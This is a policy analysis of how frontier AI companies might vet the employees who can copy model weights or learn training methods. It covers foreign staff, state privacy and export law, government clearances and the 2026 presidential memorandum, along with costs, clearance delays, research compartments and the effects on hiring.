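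The draft lists standards for screening non-US citizens and staff at offices abroad as an open question. It is hard to decide what evidence from another country is as good as an American record check. For Ines, the company could ask for a Portuguese criminal record certificate and hire a local investigator. An applicant from China could supply similar papers, but the company might be worried about the state that issued them.

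US export rules for military technology offer a partial model. According to Just Security, the rules allow some transfers to foreign employees who hold a clearance from their host government. Otherwise the employer must screen for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel there or continuing business ties. A company could use the same test for SenL-5 and judge Ines by her contacts rather than her nationality. The test relies heavily on what employees disclose, so it is better at identifying honest people with risky ties than agents who hide theirs.

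A foreign employee who passes a company's vetting may still be legally barred from using a model. Under US export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign person access to two of its models. The company cut off everyone's access, including that of its own foreign employees. The department lifted the restriction on June 30.

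### State privacy law

Several US states limit how employers may investigate and monitor their staff, and the draft lists California and Illinois as places where the monitoring may not be feasible. Illinois requires employers to get written consent before collecting biometric data such as fingerprints and face scans, which a company might want to use at the doors of a Red Zone. A company can make that consent a condition of the job for custodians, so the Illinois law looks manageable.

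California is the bigger problem, because most frontier developers have their headquarters there. Its Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act applies when an employer pays an outside firm to investigate a candidate. The employer must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry in writing and get the candidate's written permission, and the candidate may request a copy of the report.

Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organization that works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these duties can prevent companies from checking candidates for foreign influence. In testimony quoted by Just Security, he argued that a counterintelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate". A planted agent who read the assessment would learn what the investigators had found, and whoever sent the agent could prepare the next candidate better.

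The same right protects honest applicants, because an applicant whom an investigator has confused with someone of the same name can correct the mistake only by seeing the report. A government clearance process gives applicants its reasons and a chance to appeal, but withholds classified details. A company could do something similar for the parts of a report that come from ordinary records, but California's law, as Just Security describes it, has no exception that would let the company withhold the rest.

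## Proposals for government-backed vetting

The US government has the records and legal protection that a company lacks when it vets its own engineers. Several proposals would involve the government in vetting private AI staff, but in quite different roles. The government could give a company information, investigate people but leave the decision to the company, grant clearances to selected employees, or clear the company as a whole.

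### Four kinds of government help

| Form | Who decides | What it adds to private vetting | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | The company | Warnings about particular people and about how foreign services recruit | Consent for ordinary personal records; a clearance for anyone who receives classified information |
| Government investigation | The company, on the government's advice | Searches of federal records; criminal penalties for lying | Probably a new law, for staff who do no government work |
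| Individual clearances | The government, for classified information only | A decision under government-wide guidelines; automated checks afterwards | Existing executive orders, if an agency sponsors the person |
| Facility clearance | The government, for classified contracts only | Cleared managers, scrutiny of foreign ownership, inspections | Existing executive order and regulations, if an agency or cleared contractor sponsors the company |

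Suppose Daniel, the invented engineer with a generous friend abroad, names the friend on his form. With information sharing, the company could ask an agency whether it has any record of the friend. The Privacy Act of 1974 generally forbids federal agencies to disclose records about citizens and permanent residents without their written consent, but Daniel can consent to the release of his own. If the friend's file is classified, however, the agency can show it only to someone with a clearance and a need to know. The company therefore needs at least one cleared security officer, who can't tell the hiring manager what the file contains.

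In a government investigation, federal investigators would also check Daniel's answers against government records and tell the company whether they see a risk. Just Security suggests that the government keep any sensitive counterintelligence information and send the company only a recommendation about access. This might ease the problem with California's disclosure law, because the company would hold no counterintelligence report for Daniel to request. But neither Daniel nor the company would be able to spot a mistake. Because spies are rare, most unexplained warnings would be about honest engineers.

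Federal agencies investigate people for government jobs, government contracts and access to classified information. Daniel has none of these, so Congress would probably have to authorize his investigation and pay for it.

Individual clearances require no new law, but they reach fewer people. Executive Order 12968, from 1995, lets agencies clear people who need classified information and requires them to keep the number to a minimum. An agency could clear a few security officers so they can read threat reports. Clearing 200 engineers who would never see classified information would be hard to justify under the order.

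A facility clearance is a finding that a company may hold classified contracts. The company needs a sponsor and must appoint officials for security and insider threats. Some of its senior managers and the employees on the classified contract need individual clearances, but other employees do not, despite what the term suggests. The rules protect the government's secrets, so a company could hold a facility clearance for a Pentagon contract and still let uncleared people copy the weights of its commercial model. To cover those weights, the government would have to extend the rules to them by contract or by law.

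### From advice to a national project

The mildest proposal is that companies ask intelligence agencies for help. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests that a company may need the agencies' advice and support to reach SL4 or SL5. It also suggests that governments could allow only developers who accept oversight to accumulate large numbers of advanced chips. If that oversight included vetting, companies that wanted the chips would find it hard to refuse.

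Sella Nevo's 2025 proposal for IFP would have CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, work with the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency to design screening for staff with access to sensitive systems. Nevo doesn't specify who would investigate staff or make the final decision. A separate measure would speed up clearances for key people in the industry so that agencies can share classified threat intelligence with them. Nevo doesn't propose these clearances as a requirement for handling weights.

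Nevo argues that companies won't pay for enough security on their own. A developer bears only part of the harm if a foreign state steals or sabotages its model, and it loses ground to competitors if it spends heavily on security while they don't. This is a good argument for public money and common rules, but federal investigators wouldn't necessarily have to do the vetting. A law requiring every frontier developer to run the same private checks would also stop competitors from undercutting each other.

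The proposal aims to have the tools ready within two to three years, even if no one uses them immediately. For screening, this could mean that agencies agree in advance on the questions, legal powers and staffing. Nevo also wants the government to own some highly secure data centers, which private partners would help run and which would admit only vetted people whom the facility needs. As the owner, the government could set the conditions of entry without having to regulate a private employer.

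Gekker and colleagues go further toward formal clearances. In their chapter on background checks, they propose adapting both individual and facility clearances for AI companies, with several levels that determine who may use which systems. For individuals, they describe either extending the clearance process to researchers in sensitive roles or using selected parts of it, such as a check for links to foreign intelligence, without granting a clearance. The second option seems more useful for weight custodians because it addresses the largest gap in private vetting and does not depend on classified work.

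Gekker and colleagues leave the hardest legal work as open projects: finding legal authority to extend parts of the clearance system to private employment, and setting criteria for which companies must comply. Their two examples of infiltration are also weak support for clearances. One is the former Google engineer Linwei Ding, whose espionage convictions a judge has since thrown out. The other is North Korea's remote workers, whom stricter identity checks could catch.

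In the June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that private companies could not protect their secrets against a determined state, because only the government has the expertise and the power to vet people intensively and imprison leakers. Under this proposal, researchers would hold clearances, work in secure rooms, take integrity tests and accept constant monitoring. Aschenbrenner also predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the government would be running some form of national project to build the most advanced AI.

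In a national AI project, the government controls the work and can classify it, which mostly removes the usual legal obstacle to clearances. But this makes vetting a consequence of a much larger decision about who develops AI, and better checks on, say, 50 weight custodians don't require a national project.

### How background checks came eleventh

Gekker and colleagues list government-backed background checks tenth among their most cost-effective priorities, although the proposal ranked eleventh by score. The published list omits security audits, which ranked second by score and already appeared among the most important priorities. The team then merged three overlapping topics into one and added background checks to restore the balance between its two lists.

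The ranking began with five interviews, from 30 invitations, and a list of 60 possible projects. A workshop of 14 experts, half of them from industry, added ideas and rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. The researchers converted those ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so a rating of 5 counted ten times as much as a 4. Seven other experts estimated the effort each project would take, and two researchers searched for existing work on it. The team then calculated:

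cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The "+ 1" represents the new project, on the assumption that every effort contributes equally.

Background checks scored 24.20 for importance and 0.48 for cost-effectiveness. The top priority, a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage, scored about twice as high for importance, at 46.89. An online hub of security guides had the highest cost-effectiveness score, 2.29, but scored only 8.75 for importance. A project can therefore rank high on cost-effectiveness because it is easy and neglected rather than valuable.

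The background check score also depends on very few experts. The converted ratings are whole numbers, so an average of 24.20 is possible only if five or ten of the 14 experts rated the proposal. If ten did, a single expert changing a 4 to a 5 would have raised the cost-effectiveness score to about 0.66, putting it in sixth or seventh place, while a change from 5 to 4 would have cut it to about 0.30. The experts also disagreed about this proposal more than they did about most. Their ratings on the original scale had a standard deviation of 1.13, compared with an average of 0.89 across all 68 projects.

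Commercial interests are a smaller worry for the recommendation on background checks than elsewhere in the paper. Gil Gekker, Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo work for Irregular, a security company whose researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop, and Lahav and Nevo own part of it. According to the paper's disclosure, Irregular could profit from the recommendations on audits, elite test attacks, standards and public-private partnerships. The disclosure does not list background checks among these, though Irregular could still benefit indirectly if companies spent more on security in general. Another contributor, Everett Smith, co-founded Watertight AI, which sells tools for monitoring AI agents. RAND had independent reviewers look for bias.

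Sella Nevo is a senior author of the paper and also wrote the IFP proposal. The workshop's ratings are some outside evidence for government-backed checks, but people from the same circle wrote the chapter that explains them.

### What Washington has done since June 2026

The clearest official step toward government-backed vetting is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, according to CFR's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. The memorandum orders the Pentagon, the Department of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Agency (NSA) to form partnerships with willing companies to protect the most advanced AI. The partnerships "may include" six kinds of help, one of which is "assisting with personnel vetting".

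The memorandum doesn't define that assistance. An agency could brief a company's recruiters, investigate its candidates, or leave vetting out of the partnership. The memorandum is also subject to existing laws and budgets, so it gives no agency a new right to share its files with a company. Its section on partnerships names neither CISA nor the FBI, which leads counterintelligence inside the United States. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency could take part because it is part of the Pentagon.

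Another section of the memorandum orders the creation of a reserve of AI experts outside the government to help agencies with national security problems. An engineer who joined it to do classified work would need a clearance. The reserve might therefore give some company staff a way to get one, although the memorandum doesn't present it as a way to vet them.

The agencies' 120-day deadline to develop the partnerships passed on October 3. In the meantime, the government's public actions mostly concerned the models. In August, the White House completed a voluntary framework for government review of models before release. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the framework was meant to set insider-risk requirements for the period of up to 30 days when the government has access. A day later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) added that employees would have limited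 access to the models during the review and that detailed logs would record who used them. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) interpreted "employees" as the company's own.

Restricting access for a month protects a model from unvetted people, but it does not establish whom the company can trust afterwards. The White House did not plan to publish the framework, so outsiders can't tell whether its insider-risk requirements include background checks.

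On September 29 Trump and executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary safety accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: controls on the models, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. None of these requires a company to vet its staff, though a company could add vetting to its internal controls.

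Nevo wanted CISA to lead the work on screening. But CISA had no visible role in the government's next AI security project, a White House task force, according to Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*. This makes the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies the likelier partners. They know more about foreign spies than CISA does, but they also buy AI for military and intelligence work, so their interest in the companies goes beyond security.

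ClearanceJobs, a trade site for people with clearances, reports that the Intelligence Authorization Act calls for an AI security playbook covering the protection of weights, insider threats and clearance decisions, which the Director of National Intelligence is to prepare in consultation with AI developers. ClearanceJobs sees this as a sign that AI security and clearance policy are merging, but its article does not mention any power to investigate a private company's staff. Gekker and colleagues describe a section proposed for the 2026 defense authorization act that would set security requirements, including some on insider threats, for companies that sell AI to the Pentagon. Contract requirements can bind these suppliers without a general vetting law, but they don't apply to developers that turn down the contracts.

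Some companies are hiring people with government experience. Constantin notes that OpenAI has reportedly hired from the CIA. A former intelligence officer knows how spies approach people and can help a company train staff and interview candidates, but no longer has access to the agency's files.

The government's own process may be getting faster. In June 2026, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency said AI was cutting background checks from months to hours (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). An official described software that makes many small decisions and then passes the result to a human. Faster record searches would help an AI company that needs a new engineer to start soon, but the agency would still need permission to search that engineer's records.

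### Vetting people who handle no secrets

The main legal objection to vetting AI company staff through security clearances is that clearances protect classified information, and the government ordinarily cannot classify a model that a company trains with its own money for its own customers. Under Executive Order 13526, the government can classify only information that it owns or controls, or that was produced by or for it.

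One way to make staff eligible for clearances is to give them a genuine need for classified information. A security chief who has to defend against a foreign intelligence service plausibly needs to know what agencies have learned about it, and a few weight custodians might too. But if a company sent all its engineers to one classified briefing a year just to have the government investigate them, an agency under orders to keep clearances to a minimum should refuse to clear them.

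A better reply is the example of nuclear power, which Nevo cites as a precedent. US plant operators are often private companies, and most of their employees see nothing classified. Nuclear Regulatory Commission rules still require an operator to confirm a person's identity and work history, check their credit, contact references and arrange a psychological assessment before giving them unescorted access to a plant's protected areas. The FBI checks their fingerprints for a criminal record. Supervisors watch for worrying changes in behavior afterwards. The operator decides whether to grant access, and must give anyone it rejects the reason and offer a review.

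This precedent shows that Congress and a regulator can require deep vetting without clearances, and can give private employers access to a federal database to do it. But a nuclear plant needs a license, which lets the regulator impose requirements on its operator, and the United States has no comparable license for training an AI model. The fingerprint check also looks for crimes and would not reveal who Daniel's friend works for, so an AI version would have to add the counterintelligence search that companies most lack.

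CISA once offered a narrower service. High-risk chemical plants could submit the names of people with access to dangerous materials, and the agency checked those names against the government's terrorist watch list. Congress let the program's legal authority expire in July 2023, and the checks stopped. An AI company that relied on a similar service would need its own vetting to be good enough to use alone if the service ended.

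A third possibility is to make the weights secret by law. The Atomic Energy Act restricts certain information about nuclear weapons from the moment someone creates it, even if that person has never worked for the government. A similar rule for AI would give custodians a clear need for clearances. But a company could then lawfully show its own weights only to cleared people, which would be hard to manage for a model that serves millions of customers from computers in many places. Of the proposals here, only Aschenbrenner's comes close to requiring this. The nuclear power rules fit much better, because they regulate access to something dangerous without treating it as a state secret.

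### Control over the company

A government that decides who may handle a company's weights can also pressure the company. It could delay approvals before an important release, or make them easier for a competitor that cooperates on other matters.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic makes this more than a theoretical worry. It began after Anthropic resisted demands to loosen its safeguards on military use, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that by May 2026 two lawsuits were under way over whether the Defense Department could legally declare the company a supply-chain risk. Memorandum 11 directs the Pentagon, among other agencies, to offer help with vetting, although the dispute is not about vetting itself.

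The same memorandum directs agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. One policy is that no company should be able to disable or materially change an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year.

This matters for vetting because a contractor's employees keep their clearances only while their work requires classified access. If the Pentagon canceled a company's contracts, the clearances that depended on them would end too. A company that required a clearance for access to weights would then have to either rewrite its security rules in the middle of a dispute or lock out the employees responsible for the weights.

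Defenders of government-backed vetting can reply that the partnerships are voluntary and that Washington can already hurt a company without them. In June 2026, for example, an export-control letter made Anthropic suspend two models. Both points are fair, but the second is weaker because vetting would give the government power over individuals, and courts rarely question its reasons for denying a clearance. A company would find it much harder to show that an agency had rejected its chief engineer for the wrong reasons than to fight a supply-chain label in public.

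In their chapter on public-private partnerships, Gekker and colleagues suggest written rules on who decides what and independent audits, possibly under a joint board of government and industry, so that neither side dominates. For vetting, such a board could compare approval rates and waiting times between companies. If one company's candidates suddenly began to fail after a public quarrel, the board would at least notice, even if it could not read the individual files.

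### Clearances as a punishment

Governments have also used clearances against people for reasons that had little to do with spying. In 1953 William Greene, a senior manager at an aircraft manufacturer, lost his clearance largely over alleged Communist associations, many of them through his former wife. The company did mostly military work and could no longer employ him. In 1959 the Supreme Court ruled for Greene because neither Congress nor the president had authorized a process that took away people's jobs without letting them confront their accusers. President Eisenhower set up hearings for contractors' employees the next year.

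More recent orders targeted whole companies. In April 2025 Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, the former head of CISA, who had contradicted Trump's claims of fraud in the 2020 election. The order also suspended the clearances of people at SentinelOne, the security company where Krebs worked. SentinelOne said this affected fewer than ten employees. Krebs resigned within days. In March 2025 Trump had ordered clearances suspended at the law firm Perkins Coie, citing its past work for Hillary Clinton. A federal judge struck down that order in May 2025 as unconstitutional retaliation, and the government appealed.

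The judge's ruling shows that courts will sometimes step in when the president openly states a political motive. They are much less likely to do so when an agency gives an ordinary reason, such as foreign contacts. Even a successful lawsuit takes months, and the employee can't do the cleared work during that time. AI researchers who criticize the government's AI policy, or the military's use of their company's models, would have good reason to worry if their jobs depended on government approval.

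The risk depends on the consequences of losing a clearance. SentinelOne could lose a few clearances and carry on, because most of its work didn't need them. An AI company whose custodians all needed clearances by law would have to remove anyone the government rejected, whatever the reason. If the government only shared information or investigated staff, the company would still make the decision, and it could keep an engineer despite a warning if its own inquiries found nothing. This would sometimes mean keeping a spy whom the government had correctly identified but could not discuss. That danger is smaller if nobody can copy the weights on their own.

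## How many people would be vetted and at what cost

A company may need to vet a few dozen people if it includes only those who can copy its weights, or a thousand or more if it also includes everyone who knows how it trains its models. The price, the delays and the effect on hiring all grow with that number, so the dispute about cost is largely about whom to vet.

### Who can get at the weights

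RAND's SL3 benchmark caps access at 100 people for the output-limited server, 50 for the isolated network and 20 for making copies. RAND doesn't explain how it chose these numbers. Elsewhere in the benchmark it suggests 50 accounts for the output-limited server, half the cap, so the figures are probably rough guesses at what a company could manage.

The caps cover 170 people if nobody belongs to two groups, and 100 if everyone who makes copies also works on the isolated network and everyone on that network also uses the server. RAND also wants permissions to expire unless the company renews them. A company that reassigned places on the server with each new project would have to vet more than 170 people over a year.

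Some people not counted under the caps also need vetting, including the engineers who write the approved functions for using the weights and the staff who hold emergency access. At SL4, where RAND's requirements start to resemble a clearance, the security team alone has about 100 people. Adding those 100 to the 170 gives about 270.

RAND's caps on how many people can have access to the weights are far looser than the low tens that some of its experts wanted and others called infeasible. RAND thinks better software could ease this disagreement. For example, it describes two functions that would let researchers fine-tune a model without reading its weights. One runs data through the model, and the other works out how the result should change. A company that fine-tuned with these functions could remove many researchers from the list of people with access.

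Researchers who study what happens inside a model would still need access to the isolated network, because their usual software reads the weights in full. If a company limited that access to 30 people, including those who keep the system running, instead of the 50 that RAND allows, it would probably have to stop some of this research.

### Why research ideas widen the group

A company that wants to protect its research ideas has to control who learns them, because output limits don't stop anyone from describing a training method. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published their five levels for doing this in July 2026.

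Their main method is compartments. A compartment is a set of ideas that the company keeps separate from the rest of its research, together with the people and systems allowed to handle them. The table shows how compartments and the demands on staff change from level to level. Each level keeps the measures of the levels below it.

| Level for ideas | How the company divides its research | Demands on staff |
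|---|---|---|
| 1 | No compartments | Confidentiality agreements that explicitly cover research ideas |
| 2 | Managers share sensitive work only with people who need it | Training on how outsiders steal ideas; a formal exit procedure |
| 3 | Named compartments with access lists and codewords; software enforces the boundaries | Screening of new hires in relevant roles; a separate confidentiality agreement for each compartment; spot checks |
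| 4 | Separate encryption keys for each compartment | Two people present for the most sensitive ideas; disclosure of risky relationships; approval for foreign travel; searches on leaving secure areas |
| 5 | Separate buildings or facilities; nobody works in two top compartments at once | A clearance from a single country or equivalent vetting; no remote work; possibly housing on site |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, ten of whom attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Three of the 20 had expertise in attacks through people, and only one in AI research. The group was therefore better placed to judge how spies might steal ideas than how much secrecy would slow research.

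None of the five levels specifies how many people a company must vet. Screening at level 3 covers "relevant roles", such as security staff and researchers whose work depends heavily on secret methods. The clearance rule at level 5 applies to specific ideas, so a company might need to clear ten people or several hundred, depending on how it divides those ideas into compartments.

Compartments also limit the harm one dishonest person can do. Suppose 1,000 researchers all know a company's main training methods. A state needs to recruit only one of them to learn everything. If the company divides the methods evenly among ten compartments of 100 people, one recruit can reveal only about a tenth of them, and the state needs a recruit in every compartment to learn the rest. The same limit applies to planted agents, even if vetting misses all of them.

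Vetting is poorly suited to protecting some ideas. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that an idea may give a company an advantage for only a few weeks before someone else discovers it or a better method replaces it. An eight-month investigation to protect such an idea has little point. Other ideas stay valuable for years, and some of the people who know them leave in that time. The experts considered former employees a feasible source for even the weakest attackers, and a company can't keep vetting people who no longer work for it.

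### The price of an investigation

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA, 2025) set its prices for the year that began on October 1, 2026. The Defense Department pays $6,240 for a Tier 5 investigation, the kind that a Top Secret clearance requires, including the decision on whether to grant the clearance. Other agencies pay $5,890 and make the decision themselves. Automated checks afterwards cost the Defense Department $94.80 per person per year.

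The table applies these prices to four groups. The figure of 170 people comes from RAND's caps and assumes that nobody belongs to two groups. The other headcounts are invented.

| Who is covered | People | Investigation and decision | Automated checks per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A group in the low tens | 30 | $187,200 | $2,844 |
| Everyone within RAND's caps | 170 | $1,060,800 | $16,116 |
| These people and researchers with sensitive ideas | 1,000 | $6,240,000 | $94,800 |
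| The whole workforce | 4,000 | $24,960,000 | $379,200 |

DCSA charges another $990 when a case requires checks abroad. Even if all 170 people needed them, this would add only $168,300. The company could also give the 170 people a Tier 5 investigation and the other 3,830 employees a Tier 3, which is enough for a Secret clearance and costs $735 including the decision. This would cost about $3.9 million in total, less than a sixth of the price of Tier 5 for everyone.

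The fees for vetting 170 people would be about 1.4 percent of the $78 million that GPT-4 reportedly cost to train, so the fees alone are a weak objection to vetting this group. Vetting the whole workforce would cost 32 percent of that amount, which is a lot to spend mostly on people who can't access the weights.

An AI company can't simply order investigations at these prices, because DCSA offers them to government agencies. If an agency sponsors an engineer for classified work, the government normally pays, so *Why a Cleared Req Sits Open for 90 Days*, a recruiting guide, tells employers that the investigation fee is "not your fee".

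DCSA's prices for separate pieces of work give a rough idea of what a company would pay to do its own clearance-like vetting. An in-depth interview with the employee costs $1,139, an interview with someone who knows them $424, a record search by an investigator $275 and a credit check $12, plus a $90 processing fee. One employee interview, five other interviews, three record searches and a credit check would cost $4,186, including the fee.

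Private vetting costs more than a clearance because the work is repeated. The draft SL5 standard calls for rescreening weight custodians every 13 months, or four times in the five years after the initial vetting. If the company repeated the whole package each time, it would spend $20,930 per person over five years, while the government's investigation and five years of automated checks would cost $6,714. The company would pay about three times as much because it would have to keep asking people for information that the government can find in its databases. For 170 people, private vetting would cost only about $3.6 million over five years.

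### The cost of waiting

Waiting for clearances is a bigger burden than paying for them. In the third quarter of fiscal year 2026 (April to June), a first Top Secret clearance for a contractor's employee took 243 days on average, according to ClearanceJobs. Starting the case took 20 days, the investigation 97 and the decision 126. A Secret clearance took 197 days.

Other official figures are lower because they leave out the slowest tenth of cases. On that basis, ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) gave 227 days for a Top Secret clearance in the first quarter. The Performance Accountability Council, which oversees the government's vetting reforms, put the investigation alone at 57 days by the end of the second quarter in its *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* and called this the fastest pace in over a decade. The 57-day figure leaves out both the slow cases and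 the time it takes to reach a decision, so an employer who planned around it would badly underestimate the wait.

GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found inaccurate and incomplete figures in the data used to oversee clearances, including a calculation error by DCSA. It separately found that the average time for a first Top Secret clearance increased between fiscal years 2022 and 2025.

DCSA's use of AI may speed up investigations, but the total wait would shrink much less unless decisions also got faster. Even if investigations took no time, a Top Secret clearance would still take 146 days at the current pace of the other steps.

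The cost of waiting for access depends on how much the engineer can do in the meantime. Suppose an engineer produces work worth $500,000 a year and loses a fifth of that value while waiting (both figures are invented). A wait of 243 days then costs about $66,600, more than ten times the price of the investigation. If 34 of the 170 people leave each year and the company replaces them, it loses about $2.3 million to waiting and pays about $212,000 in fees.

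The company can reduce this loss by granting provisional access with an escort, but then the escort loses time. It could also vet more of its existing employees than it currently needs, so that a replacement could start at once. Keeping another 170 people ready to take over as custodians would cost about $1.1 million at the government's price. Vetting extra people works better when it is done privately, because the government is supposed to clear only people who need classified information now.

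If the company lets existing staff keep their access during the investigation, it loses little work but leaves any planted agent in place for eight months. If it suspends everyone's access instead, nobody can run the model.

A long wait for vetting could drive away honest candidates faster than spies. Some candidates won't wait, since a good engineer with an offer from a competitor can start there next month. A trained agent has much more reason to be patient, because the agent's government wants access to this company in particular. *What Sponsoring a Clearance Actually Costs a Company* also warns employers that the government's fee is only part of their cost.

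Vetting continues after people receive their clearances. ClearanceJobs reports that the government now runs continuous checks on roughly 984,000 contractor employees. Industry representatives complained that they had no reliable timetable for resolving the alerts these checks produce. An unresolved alert can stop someone from moving to a new project, even though they still work in a trusted job.

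Larger groups also produce more false alarms. If vetting wrongly flags 2 percent of honest people, it flags about 3 people in a group of 170, 20 in a group of 1,000 and 80 in a workforce of 4,000. A security team can investigate three cases carefully, but with 80 it would either need far more investigators or start to treat flags as a formality.

### What secrecy does to research

Deep vetting to protect research ideas usually comes with compartments, which slow people down every day. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical researcher, Dr. Chen, who chooses training data. She needs to know how the data affects the efficiency of a secret training recipe, but the recipe belongs to another team.

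With no restrictions, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At level 2, her manager asks the other team's leader, who sends her a summary. At level 3, a researcher inside the recipe's compartment writes a summary that doesn't reveal the recipe, and the company logs the transfer. At level 4, two people from that compartment must also approve.

At level 5, Dr. Chen doesn't know who works on the recipe. She sends her question through administrative staff. Two researchers write the answer, a security officer reviews it, and two people hand it over on a storage device at an agreed place. She can't easily ask a follow-up question.

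If 1,000 researchers each made one such request a month, and each request took six hours of other people's time, the company would spend 72,000 hours a year on them, the work of about 40 full-time employees. At $500,000 per employee, that would cost $20 million a year, more than three times the one-time cost of investigating all 1,000 researchers. These numbers are invented, and they leave out Dr. Chen's own delay and any discoveries missed because the right two people never talk.

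According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the experts who favored strong security and those who stressed its expense generally agreed that it was expensive and that the threat was real. They disagreed about whether a particular company's ideas were worth the expense of protecting. That depends on how long the ideas stay valuable, which is easier to judge for one training method than for a company's research as a whole.

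The effect on company culture is harder to estimate. A researcher who expects to publish and discuss ideas freely may dislike working under level 4, where the company reviews papers and social media posts, monitors travel and searches people's bags at the door. The people most likely to leave are those with the best offers elsewhere, and they take their ideas with them, so adopting these rules could cause some leaks in the first few months. This is much less of a problem with a small group of custodians, who can know about the rules before they take the job.

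### Researchers from abroad

The objection about hiring is strongest when vetting depends on citizenship. The main evidence is an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, now more than three years old, that 70 percent of researchers across the whole field are foreign-born or foreign-educated. Just Security notes that figures for individual companies are not public, although OpenAI, Anthropic and others have recruited many such researchers.

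China matters most because it trains many researchers and is the state that American companies worry about most. Just Security cites a study by MacroPolo, a US research group, of people who published papers at top AI conferences such as NeurIPS 2024. It found that 38 percent had done their undergraduate studies in China, up from 29 percent five years earlier. This suggests that a company that refused to hire such researchers would give up a large part of the world's talent, though the figure doesn't measure the share of Chinese staff at American companies, because the researchers studied work all over the world.

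Some candidates rejected under a vetting rule might go to work for a rival. The Chinese government recruits AI researchers through programs such as Qiming, including people with no previous ties to China. A rule meant to keep research out of China could therefore lead to rejected candidates taking some of it there. Nobody has shown how often this would happen, and many of those candidates could find work in Europe or Canada instead.

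The number of people a citizens-only rule would exclude depends on which groups it covers. Suppose 35 percent of each group are not US citizens, an invented figure that is half the 70 percent estimate. A rule covering only the 20 people who may copy the weights would exclude 7 of them. Wider rules would exclude about 60 of the 170 people within RAND's caps, 350 of 1,000 researchers, or 1,400 of 4,000 employees. A company could probably find seven citizens to manage weight storage, but replacing 350 experienced AI researchers would be extremely difficult.

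The fifth level for protecting ideas comes close to such a rule because it relies on one country's clearances. It allows equivalent vetting, but the same measure rules out routine sharing with foreign staff, so it is unclear whether a foreign researcher who passed that vetting would qualify. Ines, the invented Portuguese custodian, could have access to the weights at a company that followed the draft SL5 standard but not be allowed to learn how the company trained them.

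The best argument for limiting access to citizens is that a government can check them more thoroughly, because it has their tax, travel and court records, often going back to childhood. But citizenship is only a rough guide to how extensive those records are. An Indian engineer who has lived in California for 15 years may have a longer American record than a US citizen who grew up in Dubai. Herbig's espionage database can't be used to compare citizens with non-citizens, since it includes only US citizens.

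According to Just Security, The Information reported that administration officials had suggested a broader restriction, barring foreign employees from the most advanced models at US companies. Industry resistance kept the idea out of an executive order in June 2026. Anthropic's suspension of two models later that month was a small example of what a general ban would do. It locked out the company's own foreign employees, whether or not they had passed a background check.

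### Vetting by risk

Just Security argues for judging people by their access and conduct instead of their nationality. Its model is the technology control plan, which US companies in fields such as aerospace and semiconductors have used for decades. Such a plan sets out who may use controlled technology and under what conditions. It combines screening with physical and digital security, training and regular self-checks.

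An AI company would have to adapt the plan. An aerospace company can log who opens a file of technical drawings, but an AI model can produce sensitive information that is not in any file. Just Security therefore recommends recording employees' prompts to internal models and the models' responses. These records would also help a company notice if an employee who passed the screening later began to ask unusual questions.

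Just Security suggests adapting the government's SEAD-4 guidelines for the few people it would investigate most deeply, with a detailed questionnaire and continuous vetting. Under those guidelines, officials weigh foreign influence and financial trouble alongside other evidence, so a relative in China would lead to more questions about that relationship but would not automatically disqualify the applicant.

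Vetting can't remove every legal barrier. If an employee's job involves controlled technology, the company may need an export license for that person and must keep them away from that work while the application is pending. Some exceptions cover citizens of partner countries, but Just Security finds no comparable exception for Chinese citizens. For technical data about military equipment, the government's policy is to deny licenses for Chinese citizens. A company might therefore have to exclude a trusted Chinese researcher from tests designed to get weapons information out of a model, but not from the rest of its work.

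This approach keeps more of the talent than a citizens-only rule, but it requires more judgment. A security officer can check a passport in a minute. Deciding whether regular visits to a parent in Shanghai make an engineer vulnerable to pressure takes interviews, and two officers may disagree. A company could manage this for 170 people, but if it had to vet thousands, it would be tempted to judge by nationality instead.

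### Vetting only the custodians

The cheapest proposal reserves deep vetting for people who can copy the weights or change the systems that protect them. If 20 people made copies and 30 maintained the controls, vetting them at the government's price would cost $312,000. The company could pay these people well for accepting intrusive questions, choose candidates who don't mind such questions, and keep a few vetted replacements ready. Technical limits would have to stop everyone else from taking the weights.

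This option is the most convincing for a company mainly concerned about weight theft. Investigating the other researchers within RAND's caps would add cost and delay to reduce a risk that the output limits already make small. The option is less convincing if those limits don't work as planned, because a researcher on the isolated network would then be nearly as dangerous as a custodian.

It also leaves the company's research ideas almost unprotected, because a researcher who has never seen the weights can still describe a training method to an outsider. The company could respond by investigating all 1,000 researchers in depth, or by dividing its most valuable ideas among compartments and giving most researchers lighter checks. Investigations cost more at the start and may drive away candidates. Compartments limit the damage from spies whom vetting misses, but they slow work whenever researchers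 in different compartments need to share information.

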